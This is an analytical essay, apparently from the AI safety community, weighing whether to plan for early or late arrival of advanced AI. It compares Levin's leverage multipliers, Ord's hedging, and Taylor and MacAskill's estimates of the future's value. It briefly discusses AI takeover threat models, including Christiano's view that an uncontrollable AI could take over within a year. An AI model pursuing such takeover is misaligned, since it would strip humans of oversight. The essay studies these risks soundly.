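### How much depends on the multiplier

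Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, in which staff answered a slightly different question. He calls this use of their answers crude and says the numbers may be totally wrong. He finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones.

Only the multiplier for the years before 2029 changes in the table. The last column is the job's score divided by the degree's, so the job is better when the figure is above 1.

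| Multiplier before 2029 | Share of weight before 2029 | Job's score ÷ degree's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 24% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 34% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.43 |
| 3.9 | 50% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 56% | 1.90 |

Levin's multiplier of 3 gives the years before 2029 less than half the weight, since they reach half only at a multiplier of about 3.9. At a multiplier of 1, their share is 20% instead of the original 15%, because the years after 2036 count at only a third of their full weight. If those later years counted in full, the early share would be 35% at a multiplier of 3 and would pass half only at about 5.7.

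A much smaller multiplier, 1.2, is enough to reverse the career decision, because the degree was only slightly ahead. Someone can therefore reject the degree while giving the early scenario less than a quarter of the weight. The example supports starting work soon when the options are this close, but it is little help in judging a degree that would transform someone's career, or in deciding how a whole field should divide its effort.

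A small change in the forecast would also reverse the decision. If the years before 2029 held 18% of decision importance, and the other periods shrank in proportion, the job would be the better choice even without leverage weighting. Levin published his essay in June 2026, five months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier. If their new forecast persuaded someone to double the early share of decision importance to 30%, Levin's multipliers would put 65% of the weight before 2029, and a multiplier of 1.6 would be enough to put half there.

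Levin doesn't think everybody should avoid master's degrees, though he has taken a four-year leave from his own and probably won't go back. He also suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly as his weighted distribution recommends. If so, accepting his multipliers gives the field as a whole little reason to change how it divides its effort.

### Predictability and changing course

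In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs several considerations besides neglect, including predictability. If AI comes late, it may arrive after a deep slump in the field and through methods quite unlike today's language models. The balance of power between countries is also harder to foresee. Levin observes that this uncertainty counts more heavily against doing research for late arrival than against getting a degree, because the researcher has to guess what late AI will be like, while the graduate can adapt.

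Recent forecasts suggest that even the near future is hard to predict. In late 2024, Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027, with the American government locking down the leading companies in late 2026. By February 2026, Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI had moved to the end of 2029. In November 2026, Jurkovic expected even superintelligence before the end of 2029, and was advising people to seek a slowdown without government involvement. Greenblatt made a large error in the opposite direction. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. According to Redwood Research, the correct figure seems to be around twenty times. Forecasts for 2045 are surely less reliable, but planners shouldn't treat the next two years as known.

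Delaney also argues that people can switch more easily from early plans to late ones than the other way round. If AI progress turns out to be slow, they will have time to make a new plan, but if it is fast, people who were planning for the 2040s can't recover the lost years. Delaney makes an exception for late work that can't wait, such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. Greenblatt also expects early work to carry over well to the late scenario.

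Delaney also lists reasons for acting on later dates, but finds the case for earlier ones a bit stronger. He suggests that people should perhaps aim at the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That would be about spring 2029 using the probabilities Greenblatt gave in March and about 2033 using Ord's, assuming the probability is spread evenly between the figures each of them gave. So two people who follow the same rule may still plan for dates about four years apart.

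This favors early dates less strongly than Levin's weighting does. Levin's weighting puts half the weight before early 2030, about the 22nd percentile of the original decision-importance distribution. A multiplier of about 1.9 for the years before 2029 would put the halfway point at the 30th percentile instead. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all possible dates.

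### What supporters recommend

The practical advice has changed as the expected date has come closer. In late 2024, Jurkovic drew on workshops with around 50 participants and recommended joining the few organisations that would have influence over events. Jurkovic thought people elsewhere would have little effect if they lacked much money, reputation or expertise. Jurkovic advised researchers outside the AI companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company would use the result. Anyone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to gain credentials for a better one was advised to consider applying to the better one immediately. Jurkovic accepted that some projects would pay off only if AI came late, but thought they deserved less weight than they would if AI were twenty years away.

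Much of that advice was about getting into position before AI took over the research. The priority then was to find safe ways of handing research to AI systems, and to prepare for a pause in case nobody could show that doing so was safe. In November 2026, Jurkovic made a pause, or at least a drastic slowdown, the main goal for the next six to twelve months. Jurkovic recommends that people without technical skills take one of three routes:

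- persuading the AI companies to slow down without waiting for government;
- lobbying California for a law or an executive order;
- lobbying the federal government, if within six months there is a major incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Technical researchers outside the companies could help with a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power. They could also work temporarily inside the companies to investigate incidents and signs of misalignment. Company staff should give them the access and help they need. Jurkovic wants some people to keep working on making AI systems safe and controllable, in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

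Others who take early arrival seriously have reached similar conclusions. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose recent talks Mowshowitz describes, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and also calls for a pause. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, but he worries that some people have started to treat that date as the baseline rather than a possibility.

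The models of leverage don't easily account for a pause, because they treat the date advanced AI arrives as fixed and estimate the value of work done before then. A successful pause would turn an early scenario into a later one, and somebody would then have to use the extra time well. So the more promising a pause looks, the more reason there is for some people to prepare for what comes after it.

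None of these writers wants everyone to work on the early scenario. Greenblatt says only that "most people" should. Delaney would have people at the leading AI companies and in key government posts focus on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. Internal policy work at an AI company can matter within months, while policy in China or in middle-sized countries matters more if AI takes longer.

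The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the field's work should go towards making the long-term future as good as possible, beyond avoiding catastrophe, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain about both.

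## The view that one should hedge against early arrival and plan for the whole range

Ord thinks planners should prepare for early AI without treating it as the expected case. He argued this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the essay Greenblatt was answering, and defended it that summer in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He accepts that the world is least prepared if AI comes soon and that this justifies some extra effort, but he doesn't think it justifies giving up on everything that takes longer.

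### Why the forecast should be wide

Well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates must think most of the others are wrong. But Ord argues that when two experts disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. The relevant knowledge is also scattered. Economists, for instance, have studied earlier waves of automation that few AI researchers know much about.

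Ord's other reason is that careful forecasters are unsure. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval, as Ord described it in the interview, ran from nine months to 14 years. Ord suggests that combining the distributions of people who disagree is a reasonable approach.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, was nervous about relying on the width of these intervals. The AI Futures Project has modelled rapid progress in much more detail than slow progress, so its late dates may reflect little more than a feeling that the model could be wrong. Wiblin also wasn't sure whether a very late date represented a technical obstacle or a war. Ord complained that many forecasters estimate when people could build transformative AI, whereas most planners need to know when they will. He thought the possibility of a moratorium alone justified at least a 10% chance of no AGI by 2040. Vague late dates are still a reason to keep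 the forecast wide, but they give planners little idea of what to prepare for.

### The volcano

Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A minister who hears that nobody knows when AI will arrive may take this as permission to carry on as before. Ord compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and does nothing because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

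The other error is to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when officials who waited will have only crude emergency measures left.

In the interview, Ord said the mayor should instead prepare an evacuation plan if the eruption may come within a year, because there is no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. If it may take ten years, the town should start on the earthworks as well, so that it doesn't waste the extra time.

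The example makes planning for the whole range look easier than it is. The town can write an evacuation plan with little effort while the builders are digging. In AI safety, the same researchers and officials would often have to do both jobs, so somebody must decide how to divide their time.

### Hedging and betting

Ord proposes hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant. He contrasts this with a "full-on unhedged bet", in which people assume that AI will come soon and neglect the other possibilities. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 20% chance and spends 35% of its money on that scenario. It is hedging, because the other 65% would still help if AI came late. If it spent everything on early arrival and had no plan for later dates, it would be betting. Ord doesn't say how large a hedge should be, or at what point it becomes a bet.

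People can devote a large share of present effort to early arrival without betting on it. In the earlier illustration with logarithmic returns, a planner could spend 80% of present effort on an early scenario with a 20% probability and still prepare adequately for the late one, because more effort would follow. But this is sensible only if the work for the late scenario can wait. Ord worries about work that can't, such as starting a movement or a research field. If nobody starts one now, a funder in 2035 won't be able to buy a mature one.

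Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. In the interview, he called their neglect of early dates a bigger mistake than the overconfidence he sees among some of his colleagues. Wiblin found it even stranger that some officials already expect AI soon, yet this has almost no effect on what their governments do.

### What a later date would change

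The world of 2028 will probably still look familiar, but Ord expects much more to have changed by 2035. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old. By 2035, a financial crash may have ruined today's leading companies. American export controls may have helped China build a stronger chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips come from. Unemployment may have turned voters against AI. Ord also thinks that the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that national or international projects will replace companies as the leading developers.

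He therefore advises people to be more open to approaches that would fail in today's world, and less keen on ones that depend on the details of the present. He also advises them to be less willing to compromise their values to please the people now running AI companies and governments, and to spend less time on daily AI news. A European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project if it were ten years away.

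Ord's best example of slow technical work is a project by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to find fundamentally different alignment methods with stronger safety guarantees. Suppose governments eventually consider a treaty to delay superintelligence. If Bengio's team has a credible safer method by then, governments can agree to a delay and still expect to benefit from the technology later. If nobody has done that work, they may think they must choose between dangerous AI and none at all, and refuse to wait.

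### What a slow project loses

AI may arrive before a slow project has had any effect. Ord worried about this when he was deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He went ahead, and many people now tell him the book inspired their work on the largest risks. Afterwards, he decided there wasn't time to write another, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

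A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more to influence people. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value falls by only 20%.

The book loses more of its value on shorter forecasts. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If that is the right deadline, the book would keep half its value. At 70%, it would keep 30%. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a range that topped out at 65% before 2028, and people near the top of that range would presumably put the five-year figure at 70% or more.

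Even a 70% loss doesn't show that writing the book is a mistake, because the alternative may be worth little. Imagine a quick project that does one unit of good if AI comes late and *m* units if it comes early, where *m* is the relative leverage of the early scenario. If the chance of early arrival is *q*, the quick project has an expected value of *qm* + (1 − *q*). A book that does *B* units of good, but only if it is in time, has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*B*. The book is the better choice if

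*B* > 1 + *qm*/(1 − *q*).

The table shows the good the book must do when it is in time, as a multiple of the good the quick project does in the late scenario.

| Chance that AI comes first | Value the book keeps | Needed with equal leverage | Needed if early leverage is 3 times as high | Needed if it is 6 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
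| 70% | 30% | 3.3 | 8 | 15 |

Ord's essay discusses leverage only briefly. He says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The table supports this. At his own 20%, the risk of being late raises the requirement from 1 to 1.25, and adding sixfold leverage raises it to 2.5. In the interview, he conceded that he had perhaps focused too much on the risk of being late, and he accepted Greenblatt's other reasons for favouring early work.

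The sum is also too favorable to projects that take longer than a book. If AI arrives in the sixth year, even a book's readers will have had little time to act on what they learned. For a project that pays off after ten years, Ord's forecast implies a loss of about 40%, if we spread the probability evenly between his one-in-five chance by 2031 and his median of 2038. He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to pay off should stay with it in about half of cases and otherwise switch to something quicker.

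### How slow projects can still win

Ord's slow projects include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research or a PhD, changing career, rising through a government department, and training students in AI safety. He thinks quicker options would beat most of these over three years. Some of them compound over longer periods, because the people they bring in attract others.

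In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. That took 17 years, but dozens of people were working on it within about five years of Ord first having the idea. Similarly, "AI governance" now has hundreds of practitioners, but when Allan Dafoe told Ord about it ten years ago, Ord had to ask what the phrase meant.

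In the interview, Ord supposes that a slow project might achieve ten times as much as a quick one. Even with a 20% chance of being too late, the slow project would be worth eight times as much in expectation. A tenfold advantage is enough to favor the slow project in every case in the table except the most extreme, where AI has a 70% chance of coming first and early leverage is six times as high. Wiblin's summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), mentions advantages of 10 or even 100 times.

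Such advantages are hard to count on. A movement must grow by 58% a year to grow tenfold in five years, or by 26% a year to do it in ten. At the effective altruism community's rate of 10–25% a year, it would grow only 1.6 to 3 times in five years. Ord's examples did far better, but they are successes, and someone choosing a project today must also consider the organisations that closed and the books that few people read. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold gain still yields a tenfold gain on average, but it is unclear whether ordinary attempts are that good, and Ord gives no failure rate.

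Ord is more persuasive about regret. He thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they dread feeling like a "chump", as an author would if transformative AI arrived while their manuscript was at the printer's. Cotton-Barratt similarly thought that fear for their reputations would keep people from working on early arrival. In both cases, people give too much weight to how a choice would look if it turned out badly.

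Ord wants somebody to be working on each plausible period, so individuals can specialise in one rather than prepare for all of them, as long as they don't all choose the same one.

### Whether specialists are already betting

Ord suspects that people who work professionally on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even have begun to bet on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. His main evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early dates than for work aimed at later ones.

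These appeals are weak evidence, since people may call for early work because too few others are doing it. Ord partly accepts this in the interview. Declarations that everybody should do only work with results within a year had annoyed him, but he could read them as coming from people who think too many projects take too long and want to shift the field slightly.

One reader of the essay replied that specialists don't hedge enough. The reader agreed with Ord about wide forecasts, but thought the field did too little to delay advanced AI and too much research on alignment, which is less likely to succeed if time is short. The reader thought work on the other problems that AI raises was even less prepared for early arrival. They had seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon, and thought the best available answer was to pause AI development.

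Ord mainly discusses what specialists believe and call for, while his critic discusses whether their work would be finished in time. Both could be right, because researchers can be convinced that AI is three years away and still write reports that would take ten years to influence a government.

The cutoff for slow work also matters. Ord counts projects as slow if they need five years or more, while Jurkovic wants results within six to twelve months. A policy project that produces results in three years is early work by Ord's standard but too late by Jurkovic's. Levin's impression that the field already divides its effort about correctly doesn't settle the matter either. That would require estimating when each of the field's projects could first make a difference. Until someone does this, Ord's suspicion is a poor reason for any particular person to move to slower work.

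### Whether the experts still disagree

When Ord recorded the interview in July, his median was still 2038. He thought it unlikely that AI improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities. But he found it credible, and he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He saw little evidence that AI could do the hardest parts of research, such as finding new basic ideas, and suspected that even instantaneous programming might not change the date much. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is evidence against that suspicion, but it doesn't show whether AI can find those ideas.

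In November, several of the forecasters Ord had used to illustrate the disagreement expected AI sooner than before. His March essay cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, by 2030. Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, has since debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave this around a 20% chance, and his median for full automation was 2040, five years earlier than the figure Ord had cited.

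The two forecasters still disagree widely, so Ord's case for a wide forecast still holds. His one-in-five chance for the next five years looks less secure, because Erdil now gives about the same probability to a period of little more than two years, although for a somewhat different milestone. If Ord followed his own advice and averaged the two forecasters, he would get at least a 35% chance of arrival before 2029. The early scenario would deserve 35% of the weight with equal leverage and about 62% with threefold leverage. A planner who accepted the 62% figure would plan mainly for early arrival and hedge against late arrival.

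However, two podcast guests are a tiny sample, and they represent only a narrow part of the range of expertise that Ord wants planners to consult. Many of the November revisions are also responses to the same METR assessment, so they are weaker evidence than as many independent forecasts would be. Many sceptics remain, and Mowshowitz covers them in a separate section of his survey of the reactions. Even alarming forecasts can leave most of the probability for later. For example, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

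Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people also still disagree about takeoff. In the interview, Ord suggested that the world might change slowly even after AGI arrives, because a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but couldn't yet run Apple. He guessed that AI might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to learn to work at a senior level, depending on the job. If so, people who agree on when AI will automate AI research could still disagree widely about when it will transform the economy.

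Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. On that view, safety researchers might need to make AI safe years before it is ready to run a large company, and a slow economic transformation would give them no extra time.

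## The view that the answer depends on the goal and on what one has to give

Ord and Greenblatt disagree about how much of the field's work should go to the early scenario. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill think the right date to aim at also depends on a person's goal and on whether they have time or money to give. Their January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very rapid AI progress, compares leverage between dates and leaves readers to judge how likely each date is.

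### Three dates for automating AI research

Taylor and MacAskill's scenarios differ in when AI systems can first do all the work of AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to get there first. AI would then improve mainly through better software, which can happen very fast, so one company or government might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Most industries would have adopted little AI, and there would be no binding international agreement. AI safety organisations would be fairly rich from investments in AI companies but wouldn't have time to spend most of the money well.

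If it happens by the end of 2035, AI at today's level or better will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and governments will be more used to it. The United States would probably still lead, but China would have a substantial chance, especially if it had learned to make its own advanced chips. By 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Takeoff would probably be slowest in this scenario, so safety researchers might be able to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work before much more capable ones existed.

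Some projects are useful only on some timelines. A politician who wins state office can move up to national office by 2035 but is unlikely to by 2027. Reaching out to students and building an AI safety community in China also take years to produce results. But shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, because if it comes later, a slump or new rivals could ruin those companies first.

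When the note came out, people had almost two years to influence what happens by the end of 2027, and they now have about one. Over the same period, Lifland and colleagues came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the early scenario has also become more likely.

### Two ways to improve the long-term future

Taylor and MacAskill divide the good people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk of AI takeover, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by preventing coups that rely on AI or by helping societies reason well. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids a takeover.

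Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a version of the note under another title, includes the formula. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids it, where 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. If someone's work raises these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the total gain is

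(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first part is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. If *P* is 80% and *K* is 0.25, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, while raising *K* from 0.25 to 0.26 is worth 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. If *P* were 40%, the same improvement in *K* would be worth half as much, because in most cases nobody would be around to benefit from it.

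Arguments from neglect are about how far a unit of effort can move *P*. Cotton-Barratt's models deal only with this, and so do most of Greenblatt's reasons. But preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less if a handful of people would probably seize power afterwards anyway. To compare dates, planners also need to estimate *K* for each one.

### What the future is worth at each date

There is reason to expect a better future if AI arrives later, partly because takeoff would probably be slower. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI for advice. Taylor and MacAskill expect this to help most with problems that nearly everyone wants to solve, such as pandemics, and least with the gradual corruption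 of people's values. Philosophy, science and the design of institutions would also have another eight to eighteen years to advance.

There are also reasons to expect a worse outcome if superintelligence arrives later. China would have more influence, and if the years just before superintelligence carry an unusually high risk of war or engineered pandemics, it would be better to have fewer of them.

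In the appendix, each author estimates *K* separately for the three dates. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, and that several kinds of failure over the next century would prevent it. Each figure in the table is the chance of avoiding the failure in that row, given that humanity has avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
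|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
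| Value of the future, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. In the 2027 scenario, the main danger is a coup in the United States during a very fast takeoff. In the 2045 scenario, it is Chinese dominance. The 2035 scenario is best because both dangers are moderate.

The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. The chance of avoiding them falls slightly with each later date, and MacAskill observes that this row makes little difference to the result.

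Values are good enough if they would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's because he gives some weight to a demanding standard that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would meet. Taylor worries that people would lock in hastily chosen values if AI came in 2027. Both think that power could still end up with a very small group, perhaps 100 people, and that a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with good enough values.

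The last row covers people who start with good values but go wrong later. They might fix their views too early, suppress important ideas or fall for very persuasive false ones. Groups with different values might also threaten each other instead of making deals that serve them all. Taylor is most worried about this in 2045, because AI may by then be spreading ideas that change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill is especially unsure about this row. He generally expects the best ideas to win in an open society, but he can imagine that only a state with tight control over information could keep its people from being misled.

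Another factor is the chance of a near-best future if humanity avoids all these failures. The authors have no strong view on how this chance varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

Multiplying the rows reproduces most of the printed results, but Taylor's 2045 figures multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Perhaps someone changed the third row from 50% to 55% without updating the total, since 50% would have given 0.14. Correcting the total reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 on Taylor's estimates from the printed 1.93 to 1.75, but doesn't change the comparison with 2027.

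### How much more early work has to achieve

By Taylor's estimates, a future without AI takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and by MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

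That is the break-even point if both dates are equally likely. For other forecasts, we can multiply it by the odds against early arrival. The table assumes that the 2035 scenario is the only alternative to the early one. It shows how much more a unit of effort must reduce takeover risk in the early scenario than in the 2035 scenario for the early scenario to deserve most of the weight.

| Chance of early arrival | Futures equally valuable | Taylor's estimates | MacAskill's estimates |
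|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 times | 5.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 35% | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 1.0 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 65% | 0.5 times | 0.7 times | 0.8 times |

The forecast clearly matters more here than the value of the future, and so does uncertainty about neglect. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave estimates of total effort that differed by a factor of about twenty, which is much larger than a correction of 1.29 or 1.54.

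The value of the future can still change a close decision. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin gives the years before 2029 a rough multiplier of 3. If that multiplier measures only how much risk people can remove, accounting for the value of the future reduces it to 2.3 on Taylor's estimates or 1.9 on MacAskill's. With Levin's other multipliers unchanged, the years before 2029 then get 37% or 33% of the weight instead of 44%. The policy job in Levin's example still beats the master's degree, because it needs a multiplier of only 1.2 to do so.

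### How fragile the estimates are

Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in these numbers. They initially expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, because early arrival looked so chaotic, but the exercise made them much less sure. They think a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. For them, the main lesson is that people should ask how valuable a future without takeover would be, as well as how likely a takeover is.

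Most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two rows of their table, which are the most speculative. If those rows were the same in both years, the advantage would shrink to 1.04 on Taylor's estimates and 1.06 on MacAskill's. Taylor calls the figures in both rows "illegible guesses", meaning they don't follow from any argument a reader could check.

MacAskill and Taylor's agreement that 2035 is best is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments. Their absolute estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the date, which shows how little there is to base such estimates on. That gap mostly cancels out when they compare dates, because MacAskill is more pessimistic about all of them.

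This result depends heavily on the assumption about near-best futures. Someone who mainly wants people to survive and live reasonably well may not mind much whether humanity reaches one of the best possible futures. For them, the last two rows matter far less, and a world that avoids takeover is worth nearly the same in 2027 as in 2035. The case for early work then depends on probability and neglect, much as it did before Taylor and MacAskill added the value of the future.

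### Whether Chinese leadership would make the future worse

The authors say they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China is to dominate if AI comes late. Taylor puts the chance of Chinese dominance at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, from earliest to latest, and of American dominance at 85%, 55% and 35%. Taylor expects extreme concentration of power about half the time if China dominates, and 22%, 10% and 7% of the time if the United States does.

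These odds almost reproduce the first row of the appendix. For 2027, the risk is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 23.7%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. The same calculation gives 80% for 2035 and 73% for 2045, where the table has 75%. We can therefore vary the assumptions about China and see how Taylor's results change.

| Assumption | Value of 2035 ÷ value of 2027 | Value of 2035 ÷ value of 2045 |
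|---|---|---|
| Taylor's stated odds | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Concentration of power no likelier under China than under the United States | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Concentration of power certain if China dominates | 1.12 | 2.23 |
| Dominance by either country half as likely | 1.26 | 1.71 |

In the first row, the assumption about China favours the early scenario, but even the harshest version of it leaves the 2035 future slightly ahead of the 2027 one. Anyone who thinks the assumption is too harsh would put 2035 further ahead and require more of early work.

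China also affects the guesses about values and reflection, but the paper gives no separate numbers for that effect. If China explained the whole decline in those rows between 2035 and 2045, removing the penalty for Chinese leadership would make 2045 worth about as much as 2035. This is an upper limit on China's effect, since Taylor also worries about persuasive false ideas, which could spread whichever country leads.

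OscarD (2025) argues for the assumption at greater length in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* He tentatively expects ordinary people to live fairly well under the Chinese Communist Party in such a future, because a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and superintelligence might prevent the disasters of earlier central planning. He thinks this future would still miss most of its potential value, because liberal societies are better at taking new moral ideas seriously. He blames the system of government rather than Chinese values, since Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but does far better on liberalism and pluralism.

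This argument, too, assumes that the very best futures matter far more than good ones. It also depends on what American leadership would be like by then. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, replied that Western government may not survive the arrival of AGI, wherever that happens. He pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. He said he might slightly prefer a future under Chinese leadership, though he thought either would be incredibly risky.

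Another commenter, David Althaus, replied by citing a survey of more than 1,000 people. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. One of the researchers replied that the main results held even with inattentive participants included. Still, a difference of a few percentage points in an online survey is very weak evidence about how a government would use superintelligence. Other readers objected that China's leaders have changed their outlook several times in the past century and could do so again. OscarD thinks superintelligence could instead make the values of whoever holds power permanent.

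The chance that China will lead is easier to study than how good its leadership would be. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027–2028, which fits Taylor's 10% estimate for the early scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and hopes to stay only one or two years behind in AI models until then. If China succeeds, its chances of leading will improve around the time of the 2035 scenario.

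A lead in chips might not be decisive by 2045, when a country's ability to build factories quickly could matter more. Taylor and MacAskill think China may have the advantage in building factories. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought researchers discussed whether American strength in space could offset that advantage, since SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

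Perhaps neither the United States nor China will dominate. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly any better than it did with the atomic bomb. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week early wouldn't guarantee supremacy, which depends on how large the gap in capabilities becomes. Taylor puts the chance that one of the two countries dominates at 95% in the 2027 scenario, which seems high given these doubts. But halving the odds of dominance for every date barely changes the result.

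### Advice for people with time and people with money

For work against AI takeover, Forethought recommends planning for AI that arrives two to ten years from now. It recommends the near end of that range for researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately. Forethought thinks it plausible that they can remove at least 30–50% more risk if AI comes in 2027, which is enough to make up for the future being less valuable in that case.

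They think funders, by contrast, should plan for advanced AI arriving closer to 2035. If it were only a year or two away, the field would be short of skilled people rather than funds. A donor would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because somebody would first have to start new organisations and train their staff. A later date gives donors time to scale up. Slower takeoff might also let them hire AI systems as safety researchers, and once one system can do a job, a donor can pay for as many copies as needed without recruiting anyone.

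Two people can accept the same forecast and still prepare for different dates. Suppose, using invented multiples, that a researcher can remove twice as much takeover risk in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, and a funder only half as much. On Taylor's estimates, the researcher should favour the 2027 scenario if its probability is above 39%, and the funder only if it is above 72%. On MacAskill's estimates, the thresholds are 44% and 75%. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the researcher should therefore prepare for 2027 and the funder for 2035.

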